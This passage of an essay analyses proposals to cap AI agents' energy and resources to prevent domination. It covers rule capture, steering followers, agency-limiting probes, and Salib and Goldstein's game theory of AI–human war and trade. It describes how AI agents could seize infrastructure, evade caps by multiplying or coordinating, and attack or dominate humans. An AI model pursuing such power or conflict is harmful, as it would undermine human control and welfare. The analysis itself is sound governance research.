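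The joint-control rule, which would keep a factory manager from commanding the budgets of the factory's members, might not cover the registry. The rule counts only the energy that one agent can redirect without another's consent, and every user has agreed to the registry's terms. A society would have to decide whether consent counts when refusing would make an agent invisible to others.

Writing a rule takes no more energy than writing any other text, but the rule can change everyone's budget at once, or the cap itself. An agent doesn't need a majority of followers to pass a rule if it can choose the wording and timing of the vote. In Rehm's fishery trials, for example, agents were much more willing to pass an expulsion law if the expulsion would come later.

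Influence over rules can also be hard to notice. *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture* predicts that a dominant agent would leave the others free on most questions and control only the few it cares about. The agent might also persuade the others that they are about to rise themselves, so they don't ask for limits on whoever is at the top.

### Substrate capture

Reid and colleagues call the shared medium through which agents interact, such as a marketplace or registry, the "substrate". *Substrate capture* happens when some agents gain disproportionate influence over it and use that influence to strengthen their position. For example, an agent with a good reputation attracts more business, which brings it more ratings, even if its work is no better than its rivals'. Similarly, capable agents earn more money, buy more compute and become more capable. Reid and colleagues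 say that nobody has yet seen agents capture their infrastructure on a large scale. They rely on two earlier works for the loop between wealth and capability.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with each other over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller. Only the seller knew the wholesale price, and the buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale price to 20% above the retail price. Each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

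To measure what a weaker agent loses, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 deals that all the chosen pairs had completed. When the strong model DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, the final price was about 6% below retail. Weaker models selling to DeepSeek-R1 received 9.5% less on average than DeepSeek-R1 did when selling to itself, and GPT-3.5 received 14% less. Weaker models buying from DeepSeek-R1 paid roughly 2% more. The choice of seller generally mattered more than the choice of buyer.

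Buyers with more to spend also bargained less. Average discounts varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budget levels. Some buyers revealed a large budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price. A published cap could make this worse, since every seller would know the most that a buyer can have.

These results support the first half of the loop, that capability brings in money. No model in the experiment could spend its earnings on becoming more capable. Zhu and colleagues did little to optimise the models' instructions, and better instructions might narrow the gaps.

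The other work, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), is conceptual. It classifies economies of AI agents by whether they were designed or emerged without a designer, and by how easily their effects spread to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect a large economy to emerge undesigned and spill over easily into the human one unless someone intervenes. They cite the negotiation results and argue that rich users will buy better agents, which will make them still richer. Because AI agents can negotiate far more often than people, small advantages could add up quickly. An agent that grew 2% richer with every deal would double its wealth in about 35 deals.

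As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency and auctioning off compute, data and priority for urgent tasks. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of a fair division is that nobody prefers someone else's bundle. They admit that equal budgets may still lead to unequal results, because more capable agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of what they buy.

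A cap on free energy would interrupt the loop at one point, because an agent at its cap can't turn more money into more computing. It could still buy better software, a registry or other agents' work. Agents would then compete to direct the most energy, including energy held by others, rather than to hold the most themselves. This is an improvement only if directing others is harder to sustain than holding the energy directly.

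### Steering 40% with 1%

An influential agent still depends on followers, who must spend their own capped budgets. Those caps don't usefully limit its influence, since the followers' budgets could add up to nearly all the matter and free energy in the society. This dependence therefore constrains the agent only if its followers can and will withdraw.

Suppose 100 agents have one unit each, so that each has 1% of the total. One of them steers 40 others so completely that the 41 act as a single agent. Under Tullock's contest function with m = 2, their chance of winning depends on what the other 59 do:

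| What the other 59 do | Chance that the 41 win |
|---|---|
| All 59 unite | 33% |
| 29 unite and 30 stay neutral | 67% |
| All 59 compete separately | 97% |

Without followers, the steering agent would have a 1% chance against 99 separate rivals. If ten followers joined a united opposition, the chance for the remaining 31 would fall from 33% to 17%.

How long the agent keeps its influence depends partly on turnover among its followers. If it gains *a* followers per day and loses a fraction *q* of its followers each day, their number settles at a/q. An agent that gains one follower per day would settle at 40 followers if 2.5% left each day, and at ten if 10% left. The changing leaders on Moltbook suggest that turnover there was high, though following someone on a forum is a much weaker tie than working for them.

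Followers may stay even if they would all be better off leaving together. Suppose the 40 can trade with each other only through the steering agent's registry. Each earns 50 cents a day from each of the other 39, or $19.50, and loses $5 a day by working on the owner's projects. A follower that leaves alone saves $5 but loses $19.50. A group that leaves and sets up its own registry does better only if it has at least 31 members. If the law let departing agents keep trading with those that stay, any follower could gain $5 a day by leaving alone, and the owner would lose control of them.

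In a test of Llama 3.1 by Ashery and colleagues, agents whose first choice had matched their partner's repeated it 99.4% of the time, while those whose first choice had not matched switched 97.3% of the time. Such agents would quickly abandon a leader once following it stopped bringing rewards, but might never leave while it still brought small ones, even if a better arrangement was available.

Under a cap, the steering agent can't keep the machines its temporary followers build or store their energy beyond its own budget, but it can still benefit from a rule after they leave. If changing the rules takes two thirds of the votes, any 34 agents can block a change, so a group of 41 could stop the society from reforming the registry. An agent that held such a group together for a single vote might protect its position for years. I therefore expect rule-making to be the most dangerous of these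 channels.

### Limiting what resources may buy

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer worried less about one person owning most of a good than about goods that let their owner get everything else. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983) he listed "blocked exchanges", things that money shouldn't be able to buy, such as votes, verdicts, public offices and exemption from military service. If these exchanges are blocked, someone can be much richer than their neighbours without ruling them. *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture* similarly recommends regulating "what the token is allowed to buy" instead of redesigning the token.

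In a society with a cap, agents could use energy for heating, computing or travel but not trade it for votes, good ratings or a role in drafting rules. The registry's owner would have to list everyone on the same terms and couldn't demand work in return. Reid and colleagues suggest taxes, ceilings or resets for whatever a few agents have captured. They expect these to work best for things the infrastructure already counts, such as reputation scores.

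Agents can disguise an exchange as two gifts. An agent could heat a lawmaker's house in winter and get a favourable vote in spring, with nothing in writing. To catch this, inspectors would have to find out why an agent spent its energy, and the society would lose much of the privacy that a simple power meter allows. Blocking exchanges also doesn't limit persuasion, because an agent with a convincing argument doesn't have to buy anything. Restricting persuasion would be risky, since the other 59 agents need it to unite.

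### Limiting agency itself

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose limiting how strongly an AI system acts as an agent, whatever its intelligence or resources. They divide agency into preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking a human), and goal persistence (how long it pursues a goal despite obstacles). A system that scored low on all three would be unlikely to run a month-long campaign for influence, even if it were very persuasive.

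They would measure each part inside the model. As a language model works, it represents its current state as long lists of numbers. Researchers would give it tasks that call for more or less persistence, for example, and train a simple formula, called a linear probe, to estimate persistence from those numbers. A second probe would find a direction v in which to push the model's state h:

h → h + αv

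A controller would adjust the strength α until the first probe gave the desired reading, creating a set of "agency sliders". Yida Chen and colleagues had earlier built similar sliders to control how a chatbot represents its user's age, gender, education and social status.

Regulators could then require tests before release, set different limits for different uses, or ban systems above a certain level. Insurers could charge more for systems with more agency. Boddy and Joseph say the method still needs testing, so nobody knows whether agency has a clear enough internal signature for these measures to work.

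The controller may change the reading without changing the behaviour. Persistence may also come from outside the model. An ordinary program that restarts a model each time it gives up will keep it working towards a goal indefinitely, however low the model's own persistence is. Groups of agents can cause the same problem, and Reid and colleagues warn that a population of agents may develop goals that none of its members has.

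The sliders also require access to a model's internal workings. Unlike blocking exchanges, they can't limit humans or companies, and a person could still use a very compliant AI to influence others.

Lowering rigidity could even make indirect influence easier. The committed agents in Ashery and colleagues' experiments won because they never changed their choice while everyone else adapted. If most AI systems obeyed a ceiling on rigidity, any system that evaded it could steer them more easily, and so could people and companies. Boddy and Joseph want some systems to have flexible preferences so that they respond to their users, which is a good reason to accept some of this risk. But a society that mainly fears indirect influence should probably limit independence and persistence first, and let its agents stay fairly rigid.

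## Freedom within the limit and the case for and against it

Unlike lowering an AI system's persistence or independence, capping matter and free energy limits what an agent can use without changing how its mind works. The liberal appeal of limiting quantities is that officials don't have to judge anyone's goals, the same rule applies to everyone, and each agent decides how to use its budget.

### Neutrality between goals

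Suppose one agent writes poems, another searches for prime numbers and a third makes paperclips, each on one kilowatt. An inspector who reads their meters doesn't need to know which agent does what. A society can therefore adopt a cap even if its members disagree deeply about what is worth doing.

Freedom within the limit works only for goals that agents can pursue without changing everyone else's world. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro mentioned two proposals by the philosopher David Pearce, one to eliminate negative mental states and one to re-engineer nature so that animals no longer harm each other. People who like the first idea could try it on themselves within their own budgets. The second would affect everybody, so a society would still need a way to decide on it.

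A budget can also protect goals that don't help an agent gain resources. Omohundro worried that more efficient agents might take over from less efficient ones, and that art, love and religion could disappear because they aren't economically efficient. An agent with a guaranteed minimum of matter and free energy can use it for painting without having to outcompete anyone.

The reasons for a cap are neutral between most goals, but the cap restricts some goals more than others. It hardly affects the poet, who would gain almost nothing from more energy, but it severely restricts an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. Speed limits likewise bother people who love fast driving more than people who don't. The cap isn't neutral about the goal of ruling others, which it is meant to prevent.

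In his 2009 slides, Omohundro called for the least restrictive constraints that would work. How loose the cap can be depends on whether the other agents unite. When m is above 1, a united majority can contain an agent much larger than any of its members, so a loose cap might be enough. If agents can't count on each other's help, protecting them requires a very restrictive cap.

### Free thought and limited action

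Omohundro asked his 2007 audience whether superintelligent thoughts could be dangerous. He was inclined to allow any thought and limit actions. A cap on resources seems to fit this view well, because it doesn't restrict what anyone thinks about.

Thinking uses energy, so a cap on energy can also limit thought. A person capped at one kilowatt can still think as much as a human brain allows, because the brain needs only about 20 watts. The cap restricts only the person's heating, travel and machines. An AI system in a data centre uses nearly all its energy to think, so the same rule mainly limits how much it can think, though not what it can think about.

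In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending because they reduced the quantity of political speech, even though they applied to every point of view. It also held that government may not restrict some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others. By the same reasoning, a cap on an AI's computing needs a strong justification. Preventing one agent from overpowering the rest is a stronger justification than balancing a debate, but it doesn't support a cap lower than is needed to prevent domination.

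A limit on how much agents use can turn into a limit on what they use it for if officials grant exceptions. For decades, a state company supplied most of Mexico's newsprint, and newspapers that criticised the government risked losing their supply. A society that gave extra computing to "useful" research would create the same danger.

The line between thought and action is also less clear for an AI than for a person. Just by computing, an AI can run a copy of itself or simulate a person in enough detail that the simulation might suffer. Designing a deadly virus is only thinking until someone makes the virus or publishes the design. Leaving thought free is a good default, but that freedom can't extend to creating new minds, and the bans on destructive acts that take few resources may have to apply before the act itself.

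### Illich's ceiling on energy

The social critic Ivan Illich argued for something close to a physical cap. *Energy and Equity* (Illich, 1973) described three possible aims for energy policy: using a lot of energy per person, using it efficiently, or having "the most powerful members of society" use as little mechanical energy as possible. Illich favoured the last and believed that only a ceiling on energy use could lead to a highly equal society.

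Ivan Illich argued that motors improve social conditions up to a threshold of energy use, beyond which more energy means less equal control over it. He thought clean power wouldn't help, because energy use damages social relations before it reaches the level at which it destroys the environment.

Illich located the threshold only roughly, far above the power available to four-fifths of humanity and far below that available to a Volkswagen driver. A Volkswagen Beetle of the time had an engine of about 35 kilowatts, while a person can pedal steadily at about 0.1 kilowatts. He also wrote that both Mexico and the United States had already passed the threshold. Mexico then used roughly one kilowatt per person and the United States about eleven, so his limit on average use must be around one kilowatt or less, which is at most half of today's world average.

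Illich was more exact about passenger transport, where he put the limit at 15 miles per hour, about the speed of a bicycle. Faster vehicles let a few people travel very far, but towns then spread out until everyone has to travel further, and people who could once walk to work need a vehicle. Free transport for all wouldn't solve this problem, because everyone would depend on it equally. Illich called this a "radical monopoly", in which an industry reshapes the world so that people can no longer meet a need by themselves. He gave shoes as another example, since many Latin Americans went barefoot without difficulty until schools, employers and public offices in some countries began to turn barefoot people away.

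The idea of radical monopoly applies well to artificial agents. If shops, courts and employers come to expect everyone to have an AI that negotiates in milliseconds, people without one will be shut out, like the barefoot in Illich's example. But a cap in watts may not prevent this, because an AI can become faster through better software without using more energy, whereas a faster car needs much more power. AI agents also mostly exchange messages, which Illich deliberately left out of his argument, along with goods.

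The evidence for Illich's threshold is thin. He admitted there was little research on how vehicles affect the way people spend their time. International comparisons also count against a general rule that high energy use makes societies less equal, since Sweden uses around three times as much energy per person as Mexico and has much more equal incomes. Illich could answer that he meant equal control over technology, not equal incomes, but control is harder to measure.

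He also opposed leaving the limit to experts. He thought each community should decide through politics how much inequality and dependence it would accept in exchange for powerful machines. He expected planners who capped total energy use while trying to maximise production to end up controlling everybody's lives. A society that relied on constant metering would have to take this warning seriously.

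### Robeyns's limit on wealth

*Limitarianism* is the view that there should be an upper limit on how much anyone has. In *Having Too Much*, Robeyns (2023) defends a version about money, arguing that it is wrong to have more than one needs for a fully flourishing life. She calls anything above that amount "surplus money". Her most relevant argument here is about political equality.

Rich people can spend surplus money on politics without making their own lives worse. Drawing on the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, Robeyns lists four ways to turn this money into power. Donors can fund politicians, who then owe them favours. They can decide which candidates have enough money to run. They can influence opinion through newspapers, lobbyists and think tanks. The owners of large firms can threaten to move production abroad if a government passes laws they dislike.

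Walzer's blocked exchanges suggest an alternative to limiting wealth: let people be rich but stop money from buying power. Robeyns replies that laws can do this only in part. Rich people also meet officials and other rich people at schools and clubs, and they would keep this access even if they gave up the right to vote. She concludes that protecting political equality requires limiting wealth itself.

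Her threshold, the "riches line", is the cost of the goods that a flourishing life requires, and citizens would decide together what those goods are. She uses €200,000 a year as an illustration. To see whether someone is above the line, she adds up the household's income, including benefits in kind and the yearly income its assets could provide. She subtracts taxes, certain gifts and the costs of earning a living, and adjusts the result for household size and for any disability or other condition that makes living more expensive.

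One objection in *Why Limitarianism Fails on its Own Premises*, an egalitarian critique, is that limitarianism bases its upper limit on what people need to flourish, while its political argument is about power. Someone with €200,000 a year still has ten times as much as someone with €20,000, and can buy much more influence. A limit meant to protect political equality should depend on how readily money becomes power, just as the cap depends on m. It also needs to be paired with a guaranteed minimum. Robeyns (2023) sketches a theory that combines the upper limit with such a minimum and equal opportunities, which is close to having both a cap and a floor.

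The political argument applies readily to artificial agents because it depends on what resources can do, whoever holds them, but the idea of surplus is harder to apply. An agent that only wants to make paperclips can always use more resources, so it gives something up whenever it spends on politics. It will still do so whenever buying influence yields more paperclips than spending on another machine would. Since its own needs set no limit, the threshold for such an agent has to be based on the danger to others.

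A limit on money would also cover much of the influence that a physical cap misses. A newspaper or think tank uses little matter or energy, but it is expensive. A society that worried about persuasion might want both limits.

### The Wilt Chamberlain argument

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued against trying to maintain any fixed distribution. He starts with whichever distribution seems fair, such as equal shares. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then agrees to play in return for 25 cents from every ticket. A million people attend during the season, and he earns $250,000. The spectators were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, so it is hard to see what is unjust about the result. To preserve equal shares, the state would have to forbid what Nozick called "capitalist acts between consenting adults" or keep taking money back.

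Similarly, suppose a million agents with one kilowatt each want to support a brilliant AI, and each gives it one watt. None of them will notice the difference, but the AI now has a megawatt. A cap forbids this even though everybody involved agreed to it.

A cap interferes much less than a rule that keeps shares equal, because it allows every transfer that leaves the recipient below the ceiling. It also doesn't limit money, so Chamberlain could keep his $250,000. This answers much of Nozick's complaint, but Chamberlain could use the money to buy influence.

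In the 1970s the philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a deeper reply, which was that the deal affects people who never agreed to it, including children not yet born, because they will have to live with someone who has much more power than they do. With m at 2, the AI with a megawatt is favored a million to one over any single agent with a kilowatt, including one that gave it nothing.

Nozick himself accepted some limits on property. He wrote that nobody may take over the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. The same principle would stop an agent from buying up all the energy that others need to live. But it protects them only from being made worse off by the purchase, so an agent could still dominate others while supplying them with plenty of energy.

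Robeyns points out that theories like Nozick's assume people first acquired their property fairly, which has hardly ever been true. A new society of AI agents might start more fairly than human societies did, which would make Nozick's argument stronger. The best answer to it would then be Cohen's, which justifies only limits that actually prevent domination.

### Incentives and economies of scale

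If an agent can't gain anything more, it may stop producing. Robeyns discusses this objection in terms of tax, since limitarianism amounts to a 100% tax on income above the riches line. She reports that most public economists put the rate that raises the most revenue at about 70%. She concedes that this is a serious problem for one of her two main arguments, that surplus money should pay for urgent needs such as ending extreme poverty. But it doesn't weaken the other, the argument from political equality, because that doesn't depend on how much revenue the tax raises.

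A physical cap does less damage to incentives than such a tax because it limits the resources an agent can use without taking its earnings. An inventor capped at one kilowatt can keep all the money from a better invention and has an even stronger reason to avoid wasting energy. But society loses the inventions that would have needed more than a kilowatt. An agent that wants only matter and energy is a harder case, because it may have little use for more money than it needs to reach its cap. It might then stop working for others, which would be a serious loss if it were the best doctor in the world.

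Large machines are often cheaper to build and run than small ones. Chemical engineers use a rule of thumb that the cost of a plant rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6. By that rule, ten small plants cost about 2.5 times as much as one large plant with the same total output. Part of the difference is physical. A thousand small tanks of hot water have ten times the surface area of one large tank with the same shape and total volume, so they lose heat about ten times as fast.

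The cap would apply to ordinary businesses too. Even a small bakery's ovens can use tens of kilowatts, so a 10-kilowatt cap on companies would force it to close unless its workers or customers could contribute parts of their own budgets. If agents may pool their resources without handing over control, they can still build large bakeries and chip factories, but they lose the quick decisions a single owner can make. That loss matters little for a bakery but could matter a lot for a project that has to change direction every day.

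### Minds that need more

Equal budgets don't give different agents equally good lives. A person who depends on a breathing machine needs more energy than one who doesn't, and an AI on old hardware may need ten times as much as one on newer hardware to think the same thoughts.

Robeyns handles such differences with a conversion factor, which is 1 for a typical person and lower for someone who needs more money to live equally well. Someone with a factor of 0.5 could have twice the usual income before counting as rich. She allows this only for needs that people aren't responsible for. An electric wheelchair meets such a need for someone who can't walk, but an equally expensive scooter bought for fun is a luxury.

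If a society applied the same factor to energy, needier agents would get larger caps, which would give them an advantage in any conflict. AI systems could also abuse the rule by redesigning themselves to need more, and a company could build needy minds to get larger budgets.

The best reply is to vary the floor and keep the cap the same for everyone. The floor can rise with an agent's needs as long as it stays below the cap, which makes lives more equal without letting anyone become unusually powerful. If an agent needs more than the cap to stay alive, the society could supply the extra energy to one device, such as a medical machine, that can't be used for anything else.

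The same power over the same number of calendar days can give minds that run at different speeds vastly different amounts of life. Hanson's tiny upload thinks 260 times as fast as a human on 16 watts, so it uses about 1.5 watt-hours for each day it experiences, while a human body uses about 2,400. Calendar time is still the right basis for a cap, since rivals have to respond to each other in the same world, but setting a fair floor may require considering how much life the energy provides.

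An equal cap could disadvantage humans, because an AI may be able to do much more than a person with the same kilowatt. Omohundro thought that unchanged humans would lose out economically unless they had special rights, and he asked whether someone half human and half AI would still qualify. Special rights would make the rule formally less equal, but without them humans could be left with very little.

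### Peace through property and contracts

A rival view is that AIs don't need caps if they have secure rights. Salib and Goldstein, who would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue, begin with what happens without such rights. Humans can switch off any AI whose goals they dislike, so the AI has a reason to attack first, and humans know this. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the humans' first:

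| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they left each other alone.

A guarantee that humans won't delete AIs isn't a reliable way to prevent conflict, because it makes AIs better off only by making humans worse off. Suppose humans exploit AIs but leave them a share. AIs will accept this only if they get more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and humans will prefer it to leaving AIs alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met with 5,000 to divide, but not with 3,999. A floor has the same weakness if it depends entirely on the generosity of the stronger side.

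A contract not to fight wouldn't work either, since the winner of a war could destroy the courts. Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts instead, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. In their example, each deal brings each side 3 units. After 1,667 deals, each side has more than 5,000 units, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. Peaceful trade is then the best choice for each side if it expects the other to trade. Mutual attack also remains stable, because neither side wants to be caught unprepared. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early to show that humans intend to cooperate.

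Their calculation depends on an odd assumption. An attacker gets 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. If it could keep its earlier gains, past deals would give it no reason to stay peaceful, and it would compare the 5,000 only with what it expected from future trade. At one deal a day, trade would have to continue for more than another four and a half years to be worth as much. Salib and Goldstein also say that if the parties value later gains less, this generally just means that more deals are necessary. But if each deal is worth a fraction δ of the one before, all future deals together are worth at most

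3 / (1 − δ)

This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With daily deals, an AI that was sure of winning would attack if it discounted the future by more than about 20% a year, no matter how long trade could last.

### Whether the peace survives unequal growth

Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain worthwhile even if AIs become better than humans at everything. They compare this to a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She is better off paying an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use the chips for something more valuable.

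The argument's proponents acknowledge that it fails if AIs are short of something humans need to survive, such as energy. An AI that needed all the available energy would do the maintenance itself and let people starve. The argument also fails if an AI becomes so strong that it could win a war while losing almost nothing.

Well before that point, peace could become very unequal. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40%. If the AIs instead have ten times the humans' resources and m is 2, they would win about 99% of the time, so they expect 79% from a war, while humans expect less than 1%. A peaceful deal is still possible, but humans might have to accept 1% of everything, so property rights can prevent a war in this case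 without preventing domination.

Humans who saw this coming would also have a reason to fight early. They could expect 40% of today's resources from an immediate war, but at most about 21% of the total from a later peace. Political scientists call this danger the Thucydides trap. Salib and Goldstein argue that mutually beneficial trade avoids it, but on these figures humans would do better to wait only if trade made the total nearly twice as large as it would otherwise be.

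A cap could help here by keeping the balance of resources stable. A cap that works prevents an AI from using any energy it takes from people. An AI at its cap is short of energy, which would otherwise cause trade to break down, but if it needs more done, it has to hire someone with a budget of their own, and that could be a human. People would then have something to sell even if machines did every job better. Their wages might be low, though, because they would still have to compete with AIs that had energy to spare.

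Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one side and all humans as the other, but the cap applies to each agent separately. AIs that multiply and act together can therefore outgrow humanity while each stays within its budget, unless the society also limits their total.

Research on people gives some support to the idea that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded for a long time. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914. None of these cases involved a side whose abilities could multiply within a few years.

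Salib and Goldstein would also limit AIs' freedom. They would deny AIs a right to copy or improve themselves freely, and they suggest banning investments in weapons and political influence. They also suggest forbidding AIs from getting better at certain tasks that humans still do more efficiently. A cap in watts would let an AI improve at any task, so in that respect it would leave AIs freer than Salib and Goldstein's proposals would.
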